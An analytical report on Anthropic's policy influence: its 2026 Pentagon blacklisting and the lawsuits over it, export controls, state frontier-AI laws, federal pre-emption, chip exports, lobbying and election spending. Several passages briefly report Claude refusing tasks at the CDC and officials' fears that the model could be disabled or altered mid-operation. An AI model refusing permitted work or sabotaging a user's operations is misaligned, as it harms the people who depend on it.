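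The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the Pentagon's case without insults. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential AI tool.

This is a convincing objection to real-time approval, since commanders can't wait for a company to respond and voters can't remove its executives. It is a weaker objection to limits agreed in advance, because the Pentagon had worked under both prohibitions for about two years and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

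### The blacklisting

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be forcing Anthropic to supply a model that he was also prepared to treat as too dangerous to use.

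Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

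Officials wrote down their reasons only after announcing the decision. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

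The Pentagon had alternatives. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the blacklisting, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on classified systems. Replacing Claude took time, though. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

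### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts still disagreed when they ruled on the full cases:

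| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk involves | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Manipulation of how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
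| Effect | Ends Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on Pentagon work |

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. She pointed out that the private negotiations had stayed respectful and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She also noted that Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to distrust it. She found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond. But she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

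The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant something like sabotage or malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it deliberately trains the model to refuse a task. RedState quotes him as accepting that the company did so with "noble intentions", which the law made irrelevant. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

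Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The law firm adds that the court cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved. In California, the government had relied on refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national-security customers.

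Katsas's reasoning could also apply to other major developers, since they train their models to refuse some requests too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so that it covered any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relayed a Reuters report.

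On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still enforce the designation that the D.C. Circuit had upheld.

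Anthropic's warnings about AI also gave its opponents an argument. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the America First Policy Institute urged the court in November not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. Those statements don't show that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, but a company that tells officials its technology could be catastrophic gives them a reason to want to control it themselves.

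### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

The military contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. The $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February. The company worried more about its other customers. It told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full restrictions stood, and that more than 100 business customers had asked what the blacklisting meant for them.

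The damage so far seems much smaller than Anthropic feared. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order, and Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May. But Lin had suspended most of the restrictions within a month, so these figures don't prove that the fears were exaggerated.

Anthropic also kept its access to policymakers. Commerce Department staff continued testing its models, and by April senior officials were discussing Mythos Preview with Amodei at the White House. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws. The Pentagon could get a general assistant from other companies on terms it liked, but in April officials had few substitutes for Mythos Preview. A leading model therefore gave Anthropic more bargaining power when rivals had nothing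 comparable.

This access did not help Anthropic win the argument about military use. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses of its product while the contract lasted, but there is no public sign that they changed Pentagon policy. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which might be a small concession prompted by the dispute. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

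In a television interview on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said that the company's products were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for weapons development. That conflicts with RedState's account, in which Anthropic had allowed weapons development and objected only to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Michael had a better point about contractors, which is that if companies building weapons for the Pentagon rely on Claude, Anthropic's terms limit their military work too. This could justify keeping Claude out of that work, but not Hegseth's attempt to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

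### The June export controls

The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which lasted from 12 to 30 June, had little to do with the contract. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government only three days before the Commerce Department's order.

Here, the models' capabilities were much closer to being the direct cause. The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5's safeguards would hardly have justified such an order if the model had been mediocre. The government also sought limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so its concern extended beyond a company it disliked. But it treated Anthropic more harshly by forcing a model already on sale off the market. Existing hostility may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

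### Was it partisan hostility?

The administration may instead have punished Anthropic because it saw the company as a political opponent. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". Months earlier, David Sacks had accused the company of seeking regulatory capture. In the leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its limits.

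Party politics alone can't explain the timing. In June 2025, a Republican member of Congress publicly questioned Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. The Trump administration still awarded the company its Pentagon contract the following month, and in August it agreed to make Claude available across all three branches of government. Anthropic's staff and its views on regulation were well known by then. The main change before the blacklisting was the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use.

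The contract dispute doesn't fully explain the restrictions. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Instead, Trump ordered even agencies with no military role to stop using Claude. Lin's finding of retaliation explains that order better, but she found that officials were punishing the company for public criticism, which is different from punishing it for party loyalties.

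The judges' votes only partly followed party lines, and opposition to the blacklisting extended beyond Democrats. Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in the D.C. Circuit, and Biden appointed Lin. But Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, was appointed by the Republican George H. W. Bush, and in April she had joined the other two in refusing to suspend the designation. Retired senior officers, technology trade associations and the libertarian Cato Institute also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

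Anthropic treats political retaliation as a continuing risk. In its share-offering prospectus, which became public on 26 October, it warned that its positions on AI could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also mentioned the Pentagon case and the chance that export controls would return. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, whatever the courts decided.

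Legal warnings like these are not independent evidence of retaliation. Anthropic also told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly on AI policy, and that it expected to continue, so it evidently does not plan to avoid that risk by keeping quiet.

Anthropic was in a position to refuse the military's terms only because it built leading models that the military depended on. But building such models did not make a blacklisting inevitable, since Google and xAI also build them and the Pentagon brought both companies onto its classified systems.

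## How closely do the AI laws passed so far match what Anthropic asked for?

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI that closely match what Anthropic asked for in 2024 and 2025. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, but they decide most of what it contains. Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules, which only Illinois has partly adopted. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has mostly rejected Anthropic's advice on chip exports.

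| Measure | Anthropic's position | What it asked for | Result | Who else wanted this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | July 2024: support if amended. August 2024: benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Published safety plans, liability after a catastrophe, less enforcement before one | Legislature made many of the changes; governor vetoed the bill | Other companies also wanted a weaker bill |
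| California SB 53 | September 2025: endorsed | Published safety plans and test summaries, a ban on lying about them | Became law with all three | Three advocacy groups sponsored it; unions and civil-society groups backed it |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025: Clark called it too broad | Clearer and narrower rules | Became law, then amended to follow California's | The governor and much of the industry |
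| Illinois SB 315 | June 2026: general proposal for independent evaluation | Outside experts who assess a model's risks | Became law with yearly audits of compliance | OpenAI recommended a similar rule to Massachusetts |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws | June 2025: opposed a moratorium. June 2026: set conditions | No override without a strong federal law | Senate rejected the moratorium; no federal law by October 2026 | State officials from both parties |
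| Chip exports to China | Since 2023: tighter controls | Fewer advanced chips for China | Looser in December 2025, tighter in November 2026 | Many members of Congress, former officials and analysts |

In most rows of the table, someone else wanted the same thing as Anthropic, so the match alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed the outcome. The best evidence that Anthropic changed a bill's text comes from SB 1047, which never became law.

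### Two letters about SB 1047

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed requiring companies that train the largest models to write and follow "safety and security protocols" to prevent catastrophes. His bill, SB 1047, would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek large penalties from a company before any harm occurred. The technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill (Brice 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

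In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It headed the letter "support if amended", promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it asked for, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company had signalled it could support the bill with changes, which is closer to the letter than Lansing's description of Anthropic as having "publicly opposed" the bill.

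Anthropic agreed that developers should have safety plans and be honest about them. Its main objection was that the state would judge those plans before anyone knew which precautions worked. It proposed three rules instead:

- A company that spends more than $100 million training a model must publish a safety plan, but the state does not decide what is in it.
- Before a catastrophe, the state can act only if a company has no plan, ignores its plan or lies about it, or if a catastrophe is imminent.
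- If a catastrophe happens and a poor plan contributed to it, the company shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Anthropic called the third rule the core of its proposal. It argued that a court would rightly not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist's plot, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic said they should have a duty to look for dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them.

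Anthropic based part of its case on its experience as a frontier developer. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, yet found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic took this as a reason for the state not to set detailed rules too early. It also doubted that officials who had never built a frontier model could write good rules. A research institute could have made the same arguments, but not from first-hand experience of running such a policy.

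Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who later challenged Amodei over Anthropic's policy positions, was then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The changes that Calvin listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* can be compared with Anthropic's requests:

| Anthropic's request in July | Change in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
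| Restrict enforcement before harm | Fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat; the state could still seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Make companies publish their plans, with redactions | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
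| Exempt people who spend less than $10 million, or 10% of the model's original cost if that is higher, on training it further | Exempted those who spend less than $10 million |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Remove the duty on cloud companies to check large customers' identities | Not adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protections to problems with safety plans | Not adopted, though some rules for contractors became lighter |

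Wiener said he had not made every change Anthropic wanted but that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. This is strong evidence of influence because Wiener controlled the bill's text and himself said he had accepted Anthropic's proposals.

Not every change in the table can be credited to Anthropic. According to Calvin, Wiener dropped the pricing rules after start-ups and larger companies complained, and abolished the new division because several groups feared too much bureaucracy. The clause on the quality of safety plans more likely came from Anthropic, because it was central to the company's letter.

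In a second letter, written to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Amodei placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". He still worried that compulsory audits might focus on the wrong things and that the attorney general could overreach by seeking court orders before any harm had occurred.

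Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but his letter was more favourable to the bill than the positions of Google and Meta, which had raised concerns, and OpenAI, which wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead (ThePrint summarised all three). Some safety advocates were still unhappy with Anthropic because it had helped to weaken the bill before giving it qualified approval.

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even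 when people used them for basic tasks.

Newsom rejected the bill's focus on large developers, which Anthropic had considered a strength and defended. Anthropic had influenced the legislature's text but did not persuade him to sign it.

### The lighter law that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts to recommend a policy. When the group published its draft report in March 2025, Anthropic praised its emphasis on transparency. The company pointed out that no law required developers to have a safety policy or publish one, and suggested that governments could change this in a "light-touch" way.

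That July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed such a law. Large developers would publish a plan for managing severe risks and a summary of their tests on each new model. Lying about compliance with the plan would be illegal, so employees who exposed a lie would have whistleblower protection. Anthropic wanted few fixed standards because it expected testing methods to become outdated within months.

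Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did all of this. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

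Many of these terms also resemble Anthropic's 2024 requests on SB 1047. The company had asked for a 15-day deadline, a safety plan whose contents the state did not dictate, and whistleblower rules that excluded contractors, and SB 53 has all three. Anthropic may therefore have influenced SB 53 indirectly, through its arguments about the earlier bill.

The timing is evidence against Anthropic having had a more direct role. Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three days later. The endorsement may have helped the bill pass or made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it came too late to shape the amended text. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million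 to $1 million.

Anthropic was also one of many supporters. The committee named three sponsors, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and described a large coalition of unions, civil-society organisations and AI-safety groups. Anthropic was the only frontier developer it named as a supporter. Legislators could therefore point to support from a company that would have to obey the law, which a research institute could not have offered.

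Anthropic did not get everything it wanted from SB 53. It asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just taken away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the liability rule central to Anthropic's July 2024 letter. In his August letter, Amodei warned that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could publish weak ones and risk no more than public disapproval. SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks its own plan, but a company with a weak plan can easily avoid them.

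### Which companies do the laws cover?

| Law or proposal | Computing power or training cost | Company revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train | No threshold |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year for most duties |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | No threshold |
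| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Frontier models", in a law closely aligned with California's | More than $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | Some threshold, but no figure | For example, about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |

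An operation is a single calculation, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them. Under SB 53, a company that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

Anthropic seems to have taken its 2026 revenue threshold from California's SB 53. In July 2025, the company suggested a cutoff of around $100 million, which was also the figure in the bill before legislators raised it to $500 million. Anthropic's June 2026 federal framework also used $500 million. Its 2026 computing threshold, however, is a tenth of California's and matches the one in the EU's AI Act.

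Anthropic's revenue is far above all of these thresholds. They exempt smaller companies, but that doesn't settle whether large developers can bear the costs of regulation more easily than their competitors.

### How a company's policy became law

Anthropic called its 2023 RSP the first policy of its kind, and by the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, other leading developers had adopted or promised similar ones. When legislators were debating SB 1047, Anthropic could tell them that its policy had worked during two major launches and was a "reasonable burden" for a company of its size.

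By 2025, the practice was common enough for California to cite it in SB 53. Legislators stated in the law's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The law made the practice compulsory. Anthropic likewise said the law would formalise what the company and many other developers already did.

A voluntary policy makes this kind of law easier to pass because it gives legislators a model to copy and shows that compliance is affordable. Companies that already have a policy also have less reason to fight the law, and may want it to bind their competitors. Anthropic made this last argument, warning that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

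This is probably Anthropic's most important contribution to the state laws, and it depended on building advanced models. A non-profit could have written a template policy, but it had no AI products of its own to apply it to. Still, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had refused to do the same, legislators could hardly have called the practice standard in the industry. Turning the practice into law also required help from the Seoul summit, Newsom's working group and the bill's sponsors.

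SB 53 requires companies to have a policy but does little to control how strict it is. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic said the law would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments. Two months later, it dropped the RSP's requirement to pause training. SB 53 doesn't prevent that kind of change. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission.

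### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Jack Clark criticised it as too broad at the time, though Anthropic took no formal position on it. Governor Kathy Hochul made a similar complaint when she signed the bill in December, writing that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026.

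The changes brought the law much closer to California's. They replaced the test based on training costs with the $500 million revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the final version covers the same models as SB 53. The changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

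The final law addressed Clark's criticism, but Anthropic may not have been the reason. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul also already had a California law to copy, and any influence Anthropic had on New York's law probably came through California's.

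Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three states' laws are now similar enough to act as a national standard in practice.

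The call for independent evaluation in Anthropic's June 2026 framework can't explain the Illinois rule. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that legislators had finished the bill by 29 May, about two weeks before Anthropic published the framework. The auditors in Illinois also have a different job, which is to check whether a company has complied with the law, whereas Anthropic wanted evaluators to examine the models, reach their own view of the danger and publish any disagreement with the company.

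The Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that Anthropic supported along with Encode and Secure AI Project. OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If Massachusetts adopts the provisions that OpenAI opposed, that will be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than a law that both companies wanted, though the two advocacy groups could also claim credit.

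Two other California bills concern outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Parts of both resemble ideas that Anthropic has raised. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei mentioned private regulators as one way to encourage better safety plans, and the June 2026 framework suggested licensing evaluators. But that framework also said that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law, which fits badly with the legal protection in SB 813. These similarities don't show that Anthropic endorsed either bill, so the bills provide little evidence of whether it gets its way.

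### Should federal law override the states?

Anthropic has long said it would prefer one national law to many state laws. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that catastrophic risks might be best handled by the federal government but that Congress would probably not act in time. Anthropic therefore treats state laws as a fallback and opposes attempts to remove them before a replacement exists.

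Anthropic opposed the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, which failed, but it was joining a large majority that already opposed it. The dispute soon resumed. Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. He also urged Congress to pass a law that would override state AI laws.

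In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In its framework, the company said the federal law should be at least as strong as the strongest measures it had proposed. Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only on the specific subjects that the federal law regulates, such as testing for catastrophic risks. States would keep their other AI laws, and people could still sue under state law. However, Anthropic wants only the federal government to have the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

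By September, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing the bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

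If that is right, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported. This would be stronger evidence of influence than any match in the table, because the senators would have changed their plans in response to a company's objections. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and it did not explain the disagreement, so we can't tell whether Anthropic was holding out for a stronger law.

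Anthropic was promoting its own federal bill at the same time. Under that bill, according to Lansing, the government could block a model only if there was an imminent risk of it killing "more than 50 people". That number probably comes from SB 53. Anthropic's June framework had recommended following California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company was asking Congress to build on a state law that had built on company policies.

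### Losing the argument over chips

Anthropic has had less success with chip exports, even though it has asked for the same thing since Amodei's 2023 testimony. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In April, Anthropic supported the rule and asked for parts of it to be tighter. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May and approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December, days after Chhabra's Senate testimony.

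The administration had heard Anthropic's case many times and chose the opposite policy. Members of Congress from both parties agreed with the company, but the executive branch decides which exports to license. Nvidia was on the other side and could offer Trump large sales of an American product, which Anthropic couldn't.

The tighter limits that the US government announced in November 2026 brought policy closer to what Anthropic wanted. By then, however, its security agencies had made their own accusations of copying, and members of Congress had been pressing for stricter controls for more than a year.

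## Could Anthropic have had this influence without leading models?

Anthropic could have testified to Congress, advised legislators and funded election campaigns without building a frontier model, because people and groups without models do all three. It needed its models to sign a testing agreement, put Claude on classified networks and show officials the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Lobbying, campaign money and well-connected staff are plausible alternative explanations for much of its other access.

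### What Anthropic spends on lobbying

Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its quarterly filings, which Legilist reproduces, add up to $720,000 for 2024. OpenAI spent $1.76 million that year and Nvidia $640,000, by the count in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI but remains far behind Meta:

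| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | About $3.7 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million to $6 million | About $6 million |
| Meta | $26.3 million | About $19 million |

These totals are approximate because counts differ. For example, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) noted that the companies' own filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million. Meta's 2026 total includes the $5.9 million that Gold (2026) reported for the same quarter in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

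Lobbying probably doesn't explain Anthropic's first invitations. The company had no in-house lobbyist when Amodei met Vice President Harris in May 2023. It hired its first in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Meta already had a much larger lobbying budget, but the White House did not include it in that meeting.

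By 2026, Anthropic's problems with the government were driving some of its lobbying. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 did not mention military procurement. In the next quarter, Anthropic nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $1.56 million. Its filing for that quarter (Anthropic, 2026) listed Pentagon procurement, supply-chain risk and its acceptable-use policy among the subjects it had raised, but the Pentagon still blacklisted the company.

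Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, when its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter covers bills on chip exports, distillation, military AI, children's safety and jobs. Companies have to disclose which subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for, so outsiders can't use the filings to connect lobbying with a change in a bill.

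The Washington Examiner thought Anthropic's lobbyists were probably part of the reason for its legislative victories. Its main example was the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 to 1. But the losing side had more money. The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Google supported the moratorium, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million on lobbying that year, about four times as much as Anthropic.

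### Former officials on the staff

Anthropic has hired lobbyists from both parties. Benjamin Merkel was President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and Justin Maturo was a special assistant in Biden's Defense Department. Anthropic first listed both as lobbyists in early 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Their colleague Mary Croghan worked in the White House and the housing department during Trump's first term. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers.

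Anthropic also pays outside firms with ties to each party. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the company had hired three new ones since December 2025. One of them, Avenue Solutions, advertises its long relationships with Democratic members of Congress and their staff.

Former officials know how a bill moves through Congress and whom to call about it. Think tanks and advocacy groups hire them too, so a company without a frontier model can do the same if it can pay their salaries. The clearest example of personal reputation bringing access is Jack Clark's appointment to a government advisory committee in 2022, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude.

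Political connections can also become a liability when power changes hands. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Anthropic has put far more money into elections than into lobbying. It gave Public First Action a second $20 million in late July 2026, bringing its total to $40 million, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). In April, the company had set up a political action committee funded by its employees. US law bars companies from giving their own money to federal candidates, but such a committee can pass on employees' voluntary donations within legal limits.

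Public First, the wider network behind Public First Action, spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

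Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 winners out of 48 and two races still undecided, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Several Republicans Public First supported lost, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

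Public First also lost one of its most expensive contests, a Democratic primary in June. It spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the overall results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But voters were already turning against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) stressed opposition to data centres, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won control of Congress in a strong national swing. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also reported that the two networks had largely stayed out of the general elections after spending heavily in primaries.

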